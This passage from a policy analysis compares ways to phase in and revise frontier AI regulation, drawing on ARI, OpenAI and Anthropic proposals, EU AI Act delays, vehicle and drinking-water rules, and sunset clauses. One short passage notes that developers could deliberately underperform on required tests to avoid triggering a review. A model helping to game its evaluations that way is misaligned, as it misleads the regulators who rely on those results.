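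ARI's blueprint would not set a date for state law to give way to federal law. A developer that meets a federal requirement would also satisfy a state requirement if the federal one covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. This would happen one duty at a time, as federal duties came into force. Lawyers would argue over what "at least as protective" means, especially where a state law requires an audit and the federal law requires an examination.

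ARI's approach also gives companies a better incentive. If preemption starts on enactment, companies face neither state nor federal rules until the agency acts, so a company that dislikes regulation gains by slowing the agency down. Under ARI's equivalence approach, a company that wants a single national rule gets it only once the federal rule works.

Congress could also block new state laws as soon as the federal law is enacted and leave existing ones in force until their federal replacements begin. This would keep the number of state rules from growing and let the Illinois audits continue. But it would still prevent states from responding to a new kind of incident for two and a half years.

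### Dates and conditions

A legislature can start a phase on a fixed date or when someone certifies that a condition has been met. The state laws use dates, such as January 2027 for New York's act and 2028 for the Illinois audits. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and nobody can postpone it quietly.

A requirement can also take effect before anyone is ready to meet it. Independent verifiers are still scarce, and Illinois has about thirteen months for a healthy market for them to develop. If it doesn't, developers will have to hire whoever is available, and the first audits may set a low standard that later auditors copy. The legislature could postpone the date, but companies that expect a delay have less reason to prepare.

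OpenAI's plan for compulsory evaluation before release depends on CAISI having enough expertise and capacity. The blueprint doesn't specify who decides when CAISI is ready, what would count as enough, or what happens if CAISI is never ready. Khan reads the House discussion draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI. Under a condition like this, anyone who can keep CAISI's budget low can postpone the requirement indefinitely without voting against it.

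ARI's three phases of checking shift work from government examiners to accredited verifiers one domain at a time, so cyber could reach the third phase while loss of control was still in the first. The phases also depend on a condition, since an official such as the Commerce Secretary would have to certify, using fixed criteria, that enough verifiers exist. But a delay here would do much less damage.

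ARI doesn't know whether a robust market of verifiers will ever emerge. If it doesn't, government examiners would keep doing the work, but under OpenAI's plan, evaluation would not be compulsory unless the condition were met. Before choosing a condition as a trigger, a drafter should check what protection people would have if it were never met.

The later phases would need many more verifiers. Suppose there are five developers, each examined once per cycle in each of five domains. In the second phase, the government and the verifiers would each do 25 examinations. In the third, verifiers would take over most of the government's share and do nearly 50. Before certifying the move to the third phase, the official would therefore need evidence that verifiers had about twice the capacity needed in the second.

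ARI would also change the verifiers' incentives as their role grew. Verifiers could have limited protection from lawsuits while the government examined the same domain, but would lose it as people came to rely on their work. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would limit how much of a verifier's revenue came from any one developer. With only five developers, the cap couldn't be strict, because a verifier with no other business could meet a 20% cap only by earning the same amount from each.

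The first phase of ARI's plan is the difficult part. It has no condition attached, so the government would need examiners in all five domains from the start, when it has very few. ARI asks for dedicated funding and hiring powers but allows no time for recruitment.

Khan also thinks the government could do the assessments itself, because there are only about five frontier developers and outside assessors are most useful when there are too many assessments for officials to handle. This would save time only if accrediting outside assessors took longer than the 12-month rulemaking that runs alongside it. If accreditation took 9 months, using government examiners would save no time. If it took 24 months, audits by outside assessors would start after 42 months instead of 30, and government examiners could avoid that 12-month delay if the agency managed to hire them while it wrote the rules.

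A legislature can also combine the two triggers, so that a phase begins when an official certifies readiness or on a fixed deadline, whichever comes first. The European Commission proposed this for part of the AI Act after that part's original start date became unworkable.

### Europe's timetable

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties start on different dates. The largest group of duties covers "high-risk" systems, which are mostly particular uses of AI rather than frontier models. They include software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, and AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates.

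| Duties | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

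The high-risk duties were delayed largely because the technical standards were late. These standards are voluntary, but following a harmonised one makes compliance much easier to prove. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, publish a standard, the Commission checks that it reflects the law, and the EU then lists it in its Official Journal. Systems that follow the standard are presumed to comply only after that listing, and only with the parts of the act the standard covers.

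The first plan left plenty of time for this. A timeline from the Council of the European Union shows that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final act. The deadline was April 2025, sixteen months before the high-risk duties were due to begin. In the second quarter of 2025, the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the same month as the duties. This left no time to check the standards or for companies to adopt them.

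Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. The committee was also one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation, and it needed broad agreement.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft could skip the final formal vote if national members supported it at the consultation stage. The committee would address their comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that supporters thought this balanced urgency and openness, while some of the people drafting the standards thought it would probably seriously harm standardisation.

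The faster procedure shows how a date can contribute to lock-in. It allows a standard to gain legal effect before known objections have been answered, and companies then build their systems around that version. CEN and CENELEC promised to start on the next version immediately after publication, but this helps only if companies are willing to change their systems again.

The first harmonised standard to support the EU AI Act covers only quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the standards bodies adopted it on July 12, only three weeks before the high-risk duties were originally due, and that it took effect on October 14, ten weeks after that date. Companies still lack harmonised standards for the rest of the high-risk requirements.

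### How the dates moved

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other compliance tools. The rules would have applied to the listed uses six months after the Commission confirmed that the tools were ready, and to regulated products after twelve months (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The latest start dates were December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for regulated products.

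In *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), the law firm William Fry told clients to keep preparing for August 2026. Nobody knew when the standards would be ready, when the Commission would decide, or whether the proposal would pass.

Industry groups disagreed about what should trigger the duties. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the duties tied to standards and official guidance. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, preferred fixed dates. Telecoms companies asked for a full year after the standards were in place. Consumer groups and digital rights campaigners objected to the delay itself.

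The Council and the European Parliament chose fixed dates, using the latest ones in the Commission's proposal. This gave companies certainty but removed the chance of protecting the public earlier. Under the proposal, if the Commission had confirmed readiness in January 2027, the duties for listed uses would have begun in July 2027, five months before the date that now applies.

The change became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble attributes the change to late standards and guidance, and to governments that were late in setting up national authorities. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. By then, companies that had followed their lawyers' advice to prepare had spent money that less careful competitors had saved.

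### Whether the delay shows phasing working or failing

Phasing worked in one respect, because the act's separate dates let the EU postpone the high-risk duties without suspending the rest. The duties on general-purpose models, the part closest to frontier regulation, began on time, as did the power to fine their developers. Those developers already had the code of practice to follow, because its drafters had worked much faster than the standards committee.

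Applying the high-risk duties in August 2026 would also probably have benefited no one in countries that had no authority to enforce them. Niestadt reports that Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the extension reasonable.

The strongest reason to call it a failure is that companies could have met the high-risk requirements without harmonised standards, though at higher cost and with more legal risk. By contrast, a company cannot meet a duty to be audited if there are no auditors. The Commission estimated that moving the dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it did no separate impact assessment. Niestadt mentions no estimate of the harm that the delay would allow.

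Some of that harm will continue after the delay ends. The act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, but systems used by public authorities have special rules. The Omnibus applies the exemption to each type and model, so once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same design. Delaying the duties by sixteen months therefore lets recruitment and credit systems released during that time qualify for the exemption. A frontier law could avoid this by applying each new duty to every model still in use.

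Moving the dates also meant passing a new law to amend the act, and a legislature can't easily limit that kind of debate to the timetable. Lawmakers used the opportunity to ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and to weaken the duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI.

The delay therefore resulted more from poor scheduling than from phasing. By mid-2025, when the standards deadline moved to August 2026, the original date clearly allowed no time for the remaining steps. But the Commission didn't propose a change until November, and the new law took another eight months. The act had no procedure for adjusting one date when an earlier step ran late.

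A frontier law could postpone a duty if the agency is late publishing the test methods for it. For example, if the methods weren't published twelve months before the duty was due to begin, the law could postpone the duty by the length of the delay, up to twelve months. Companies would learn of the change a year ahead, and the limit would prevent the agency from postponing the duty forever by being late. If the methods still weren't ready when the limit ran out, a simpler version of the duty could take effect, such as requiring developers to run the best test available and report the result.

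The new European dates have no such procedure either. Legal 500 stresses that they don't depend on standards being published and advises companies not to plan on another extension. The preamble to the Omnibus tells the Commission to have the remaining support ready in good time, but nothing happens automatically if it doesn't. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the act will take full effect in 2028.

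### Automated lane keeping, widened by stages

UN Regulation No. 157 was phased in the opposite direction, with the regulator gradually letting companies do more. It covers systems that drive a car within its lane while the driver stops watching the road. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted it in June 2020, with a speed limit of 60 km/h. Drivers could use such a system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so in practice it was for motorway traffic jams. In June 2022 the forum raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes, effective January 2023.

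The forum had very little experience from public roads when it took that step. Honda had leased about a hundred cars with a traffic-jam system in Japan from March 2021, and Mercedes-Benz had begun selling one in Germany only a month before the vote. Evidence from traffic jams would also have been of little use for judging safety at motorway speeds. With the same braking force, a car needs about 4.7 times as much distance to stop from 130 km/h as from 60 km/h, so its sensors have to detect obstacles much further away.

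The case for the higher limit rested mainly on engineering. The amended regulation ties a system's maximum speed to how far its sensors can detect, and national authorities test each system before approving it, so a carmaker can't automatically use the 130 km/h limit. In December 2024, two and a half years after the vote, Germany approved a Mercedes system for 95 km/h.

This precedent only weakly supports the idea that an early, narrow phase will produce the evidence for the next one. Few people bought the cars, so the first stage produced little data. An AI law that at first covered one or two developers could have the same problem.

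The regulation is more useful as an example of incentives. A carmaker couldn't sell a faster system until regulators had agreed on how to approve one, so it had good reason to help them finish. Frontier developers in the United States can generally release a model unless a rule or an order stops them, so they can benefit when a test method stays unfinished. Ayobami's proposal to license only models at the highest risk level would reverse that incentive for those models. The regulator would also have to identify those models before release, and the first step toward that is developing the same missing tests.

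## Reviewing and revising standards after adoption

A standard can become outdated even if it was adopted at the right time. To keep it useful, somebody has to notice when a test no longer measures the danger, have the power to replace it, and act before the old test does much harm. Legislators have five main tools for this.

| Tool | Who acts | If nobody acts | How it can stall or be captured |
|---|---|---|---|
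| Fixed review cycle | The agency, by a set date | The old standard stays | The agency misses the date, or approves the standard without studying it |
| Review started by a trigger | Whoever can declare that the event has happened | The old standard stays | Developers keep results just short of the trigger |
| Delegated power to change a threshold | The agency, when it chooses | The old threshold stays | Companies and governments lobby for a convenient number |
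| Ratchet | The agency, in one direction only | The current level stays | Companies fight every increase, because nobody can undo it |
| Sunset clause | The legislature | The rule ends | Opponents only have to cause delay |

With the first four, the old standard stays in force if the agency does nothing, so the law needs some way to make the agency act. Under a sunset clause, a standard expires unless the agency renews it, so inaction can end a good rule as well as a bad one.

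### How often to review

Analyses of 2026 data by the UK AI Security Institute and others suggest that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. Ho and colleagues estimated closer to five months. The table shows how much task length would grow at each rate.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every four months | Doubling every five months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 2.3-fold |
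| 1 year | 8-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 18 months | 23-fold | 12-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 28-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 147-fold |

At the faster rate, if a model can complete one-hour tasks today, its successors would be able to complete eight-hour tasks a year from now and 512-hour tasks, about 13 working weeks, three years from now.

Delays in revising a standard matter most for tests made up of tasks, which need enough hard tasks to last until a replacement takes effect. With yearly reviews and six months for companies to prepare, a fault that appears just after a review can last 18 months. If models can now complete ten-hour tasks, the test would need tasks of about 230 hours, or nearly six working weeks, to last that long. Somebody would have to design those tasks and pay skilled people to complete them to find out how long they take.

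A legislature could reasonably review capability tests every six to twelve months and reporting duties every three years, because duties such as incident reporting go out of date much more slowly than tests. The estimates of growth in task length don't show that every standard needs a review every few months. A 512-fold increase in task length doesn't make a model 512 times as likely to help with a biological weapon, and most of the tasks behind these estimates involve software. The three-year figures also extend the trend far beyond what anyone has measured.

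### Scheduled reviews

Anthropic proposes that a government agency review who counts as a covered developer at least once a year, with input from companies, academics and civil society. Anthropic also expects the list of risks and the related requirements to need changes, but sets no date for reviewing them.

ARI would put more on a schedule. After developers file their first frameworks, the regulator would periodically update the minimum standards, using developers' own research, CAISI's analysis, independent safety research and the combined findings of examinations. It would also review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle. ARI doesn't specify the length of either cycle, though at the rates above it matters a great deal whether a cycle lasts one year or three.

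Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen studied this kind of arrangement in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010). They define planned adaptation as a commitment in advance to reconsider a policy, combined with an organised effort to produce new evidence in time for that decision. They searched American environmental, health and safety regulation for programmes with both features and found only a handful. ARI's plan has both, because each round of examinations would supply evidence for the next standards. Anthropic's plan commits to reconsidering only its coverage, though it also calls for developers to submit risk reports every six months, which would supply some of the evidence.

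A scheduled review can still run late. The Clean Air Act tells EPA to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, with advice from a committee of outside scientists. EPA completed reviews of its limits on particle pollution in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, at intervals of six to ten years. The American Lung Association had to sue to get the 1997 decision, which it could do because the Act lets citizens enforce the agency's deadlines in court. An AI law would need a similar provision for its review dates to have much effect.

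Frequent reviews also take up scarce staff time. If an agency revised the standards for five domains every year and each revision took nine months, it would have an average of nearly four revisions under way at once.

### A review that two administrations answered differently

EPA's review of its greenhouse-gas standards for cars settled very little, even though it had a deadline, a list of criteria and a great deal of evidence. In 2012 the agency set standards for cars and light trucks through model year 2025. Because the last of those years were far off, it promised to decide by April 1, 2018, whether the standards for model years 2022–2025 were still appropriate. It had to consider technology, cost, safety, the effect on the industry and several other factors. If it found the standards inappropriate, it had to start a new rulemaking, and the existing standards would stay in force until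 that was finished.

EPA upheld its light-duty vehicle standards for model years 2022-2025 on January 12, 2017, almost fifteen months early and eight days before President Trump took office. EPA's *Final Determination on the Appropriateness of the Model Year 2022-2025 Light-Duty Vehicle* (2017) put the average cost of meeting the 2025 standard at $875 a vehicle, down from about $1,100 in the 2012 estimate, and the net benefits at nearly $100 billion. EPA justified deciding early by citing the industry's need for long-term certainty.

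The certainty lasted about two months, until the new administration announced in March 2017 that it would reconsider. EPA records that its new administrator signed the reversal on April 2, 2018. According to EPA's *Mid-Term Evaluation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards* (2018), sales of electrified vehicles had fallen since 2013, and many carmakers had begun using saved credits to comply. In the notice, EPA also criticised the first review for allowing less than 30 days for comment, over the holidays.

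Some of EPA's other reasons for the reversal were weaker. It objected that the fuel prices in the 2012 rule were out of date, but the 2017 review had already replaced them, cutting the forecast for 2025 from $4.21 a gallon to $2.97 in 2015 dollars. *EPA fails to do its homework on light-duty standards* (2018), by the energy-efficiency group ACEEE, contrasted the 1,200-page technical report that began the review with the reversal, which it said contained no new EPA analysis. EPA claimed in its notice to have developed new data, but it relied heavily on figures from carmakers.

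Opponents could immediately sue over a decision to keep the standards, while a decision against the standards only began a rulemaking. When states sued over the reversal, a federal appeals court dismissed the case in October 2019 because the agency had not yet taken a final action.

EPA then issued weaker replacement standards in 2020 and tightened them in 2021 and again in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). The 2022–2025 standards that the first review upheld never applied as written. On February 12, 2026, EPA repealed all its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles, along with the 2009 finding they depended on, according to its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). The Congressional Research Service dates the repeal to February 16, but EPA's own date is the better one. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) gives April 20 as the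 date the repeal took effect.

On October 5 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the repeal while lawsuits against it continue, according to the Climate Litigation Database. *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, finds EPA's arguments unpersuasive because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. Its author doesn't support the standards and once argued in court papers that the Act doesn't cover those gases.

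The review didn't cause the reversal, since any administration can start a rulemaking. But EPA had to decide whether the standards were still "appropriate", which mixed technical and political questions, and it had never specified what evidence would count against them. A review of an AI standard could be limited to a narrower question, such as whether two teams still get the same result from a test. A new administration could still weaken the standard, but it would find it harder to present a change of policy as a technical finding.

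### Reviews that an event starts

A law could also set a narrow trigger for an early review. For example, it could require one within 60 days of two developers' models scoring above 90% on a required test, because in Ho and colleagues' model a benchmark provides little information beyond that point. If progress sped up, the review would come sooner. But developers run many of the tests themselves, and one that wanted to avoid a review could try less hard to get good results from its model. Results from government examiners and outside testers should therefore be able to trigger a review too.

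Under the European AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that seems to pose a systemic risk. The Commission can then bring the model under the stricter rules, even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, but it doesn't have to act. A developer whose model is above that threshold can argue that the stricter rules shouldn't apply to it. Both procedures let the Commission correct mistakes about individual models without changing the threshold.

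In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes the rules. The FAA has 90 days to respond and must give reasons for any refusal. An independent investigator is valuable because an agency has some reason not to find fault with a standard it wrote. A similar board for AI could have investigated the July breach and recommended changes to the rules on test environments, but it could do much less about a test that was failing before any accident had happened.

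Rules that change when a condition is met need to name the person who decides that it has been met. Anthropic suggests that risk reports may have to come more often than every six months if AI progress accelerates. It also suggests that policymakers could start with lighter enforcement and reconsider as models and independent evaluators improve. Its framework doesn't assign anyone to decide when either change has happened. A developer could argue that progress hadn't accelerated, and an official who disagreed would have no agreed figure to cite.

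### Power to change a threshold

A review achieves little if the agency can't change what it finds wrong. The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, which can change technical parts of a law without new legislation. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. If the Commission adopted a new threshold in January 2027 and neither body objected, it would take effect between April and July.

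That is quick by legislative standards, but the Commission has no deadline for using the power. Since there are reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it, the easiest course is to leave it alone. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. If neither does, the Commission can keep both the power and the existing threshold indefinitely without making a decision.

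A standard written as a formula can adjust without a new decision by the regulator. EPA's vehicle standards, for instance, set each carmaker's target according to the size of the vehicles it sold. Between 2012 and 2017, forecasts of what people would buy in 2025 shifted towards trucks, and the expected fleet average fell from 54.5 to 51.4 miles per gallon without any amendment. An AI law could set its threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, so that it kept covering the frontier as runs grew.

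The car example also shows the drawback, because the formula made the overall target easier as vehicles got bigger. An AI formula tied to the largest training run would have a similar weakness, since one developer's enormous run could raise the threshold above all its rivals' runs and exempt them. Tying the formula to the tenth-largest run would make that much harder. A rising threshold would still be wrong for a rule meant to catch a fixed capability.

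### Why binding American rules change slowly

The Administrative Procedure Act requires American agencies to go through notice and comment when they revise a binding rule, and then to explain the result. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court threw out the government's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency hadn't explained it properly. An agency therefore has to give reasons for removing a rule, just as it does for adopting one. Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), it doesn't have to prove that its new policy is better than the old one, but it must admit that it is changing course. It must also explain more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings or if people have relied on the old policy.

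Significant rules normally also go to the White House for review, which can take 90 days. A major rule then waits at least 60 days before taking effect, while Congress decides whether to reject it. If Congress rejects it, the agency can't issue a substantially similar rule without a new law, so one rejected update could block later attempts to fix the same standard.

A 2009 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average to complete, with a range of one year to nearly fourteen. At the faster rate above, task length would double twelve times in four years, growing about 4,100-fold. An agency that took that long to replace a test would be applying the new one to models far more capable than those that existed when the work began.

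Khan criticises OpenAI's blueprint because it calls for institutions that update their standards over time but doesn't mention this process. She also warns that a body with wide discretion to rewrite its standards is always open to influence by the company that knows most about the technology. Public consultation helps prevent that and lets companies plan. It also causes the delay, but a law that exempted AI standards from the process would lose both benefits.

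The Cato Institute, by contrast, notes that NIST continually revises its guidance and that companies are usually eager to adopt it, even though most of it is voluntary. Cato argues that Senator Cantwell's framework would undermine this if it made NIST's standards mandatory. Mandatory standards would indeed be harder to revise, because the requirements above would apply. But NIST's guidance is easy to revise partly because nobody has to follow it, and a developer with a dangerous model has the most to gain from ignoring it.

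Drinking-water law keeps the duty binding while making the test method easy to update. EPA sets the limit on a contaminant through a full rulemaking, but it can approve an additional laboratory method by publishing a notice, without changing the rule. An AI law could require developers to use one of the approved tests for a given danger and let the agency add tests in the same way. Adding a better test would not remove a bad one, however, and developers could keep using the bad one because it was easier to pass.

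### Ratchets and ARI's safety margins

A ratchet lets a regulator tighten a standard but not loosen it. The main argument for one is that it prevents reversals like the one over vehicles. In January 2001, just before President Clinton left office, the Energy Department raised the minimum efficiency of home air conditioners by 30%. The Bush administration replaced this with a 20% increase. A federal appeals court struck down the replacement in 2004, and the stricter standard survived, because Congress had written a ratchet into the energy statute that forbids the department to weaken a standard it has published.

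Under ARI's ratchet, the regulator could add risk domains but never remove one. Developers couldn't deploy a system that showed behaviour an earlier standard had prohibited. Advances in AI safety might let the regulator relax technical requirements, but the public could never have lower "safety margins" than in the previous cycle.

The third part should keep the ratchet from locking in a bad test, but ARI doesn't define a safety margin. Suppose the first standard forbids the release of any model that scores above 20% on a written biology test. Researchers later find that the written test is a poor guide to success in a laboratory and develop a better test. A new model scores 35% on the written test but gives novices no measurable help in the lab. If the safety margin is the distance below the old limit, it has fallen and the regulator can't drop the written test, but the regulator can drop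 it if the margin is measured by the chance of serious harm, which hasn't risen.

Under the second part of the ratchet, a score above 20% might still count as previously prohibited behaviour. Developers then couldn't release the model, even if the regulator thought its safety margin was adequate.

The regulator can always tighten a test that is too lenient, but ARI's ratchet could lock in one that is too strict or measures the wrong thing. Such a test is harder to remove, and a cautious regulator would probably keep it and add a better one beside it. If each test had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the model would fail at least one of ten tests about 40% of the time.

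Congress could reduce this problem by defining the safety margin as the expected harm to the public. The regulator could then retire a test after publishing evidence that the test doesn't predict harm. It could gather that evidence by having developers run the old and new tests side by side for one cycle and comparing which models each test blocks. The Safe Drinking Water Act similarly requires a revised limit to protect people's health at least as well as the old one.

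But expected harm is harder to measure than a test score, and an administration that wanted weaker rules could produce a low estimate. Two administrations reviewing the vehicle standards looked at largely the same record and reached opposite conclusions within fifteen months. A ratchet tied to a fixed test score would prevent such reversals, but it would also keep that score in use after people had stopped trusting it. A reasonable compromise would be to require an independent scientific panel to agree before regulators retire a test.

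### Recombinant DNA and rules that loosened

ARI would let regulators relax standards when safety methods improve. Regulators may also find that the danger was smaller than they feared, as happened with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms.

In the early 1970s, biologists worried that bacteria carrying foreign genes might escape and cause disease. After a voluntary pause and a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, required weakened strains of bacteria for riskier work, and banned six kinds of experiment, including deliberate release into the environment. Copying random fragments of monkey DNA in bacteria required one of the two highest levels of containment.

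NIH published the first major relaxation of its guidelines in December 1978, effective the following month. In January 1980 it allowed most work with *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, at the lowest level of containment. Further relaxations followed, and NIH still maintains the guidelines today.

At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic strain. To test whether the danger was real, researchers at NIH put the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and exposed mice to them. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. But they published those results in March 1979, after the first relaxation, so that decision rested largely on expert judgement and on several years of work without a known accident.

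The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), disputes that evidence drove the change. She argues that biologists and the new biotechnology industry wanted fewer controls and shaped which risks the experts discussed. The government had some concern about this at the time, and in 1978 it enlarged the committee that advised NIH and gave about a third of the seats to people from outside the field. The absence of a known disaster since then supports the decision to relax the controls, but doesn't prove that the process was sound.

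NIH could revise the guidelines quickly because they were conditions attached to research grants, not a statute. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have put controls into law, but passed none. Because the guidelines applied through grants, private companies were not bound by them unless they chose to follow them. The federal government has no comparable leverage over frontier developers, who don't depend on its research grants.

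A ratchet defined by containment levels would have forbidden all of these changes, while one defined by expected harm would have allowed them if NIH could show that the original estimate was too high. ARI's text lists only advances in safety as a reason for relaxing requirements, so Congress would need to add new evidence about the danger as a second reason. Such evidence may be harder to get for AI, because a finding that one model is harmless may not hold for its successor, whereas the bacterium the biologists studied stayed much the same from year to year.

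### Whether sunset clauses produce real review

A sunset clause is meant to make legislators reconsider a law by ending it unless they renew it. ARI's whole plan would expire nine years after enactment. In the later years, separate reviews would examine how well each function worked, including any shift of examinations to private verifiers, and GAO would review every function before the plan expired.

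At the faster rate, nine years is 27 doublings, or growth of more than 100 million-fold. The trend shouldn't be expected to last that long, but the sunset is still too slow to keep tests current. It can only make Congress decide whether the whole system should continue. Staggering the reviews helps with that decision, because Congress would get the evidence in parts instead of in one large report just before the deadline.

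Sunset laws have had mixed results. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states had followed by the early 1980s. Roughly a third of them later suspended or repealed their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system and gave the job to a permanent commission with its own staff, whose reviews have led the legislature to abolish or merge dozens of agencies.

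Congress has often renewed expiring laws with few changes. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 put an end date on 16 surveillance powers. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent, and it extended the others several times, sometimes for only a few months. The clearest reform came in 2015, when Congress ended the government's bulk collection of telephone records. The expiry date gave reformers an opportunity, but the evidence came from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, which provided information that legislators had lacked during the earlier renewals.

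Expiry dates also give companies repeated reasons to lobby. Rebecca Kysar argues in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that temporary tax provisions let legislators collect support from the same interest groups at each renewal. Frontier developers would have leverage in the eighth year of ARI's plan, because supporters might accept a weaker law rather than none.

A useful programme can also expire without a vote to end it. Federal security standards for chemical plants, which aimed to keep dangerous chemicals away from terrorists, lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to renew them, but one senator blocked quick passage in the Senate. The government lost its power to inspect the plants, and two years later Congress still hadn't restored it.

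If ARI's plan lapsed in the same way, a federal floor that regulators were never allowed to lower would disappear completely. State laws would soften the loss, because ARI would leave them in force. If a federal law had displaced the state laws, neither federal nor state rules would remain when it ended, unless it provided for the state laws to revive.

A sunset clause would do more good and less harm if it applied to particular technical conditions rather than to the underlying duties. For example, a specific biology test could expire two years after adoption unless the agency published evidence that it still worked, while the duty to test for biological danger continued. If the agency missed the deadline, developers would have to use the best available method and defend it to the agency. An overworked agency might therefore let an old test lapse, but it would keep the power to require testing.
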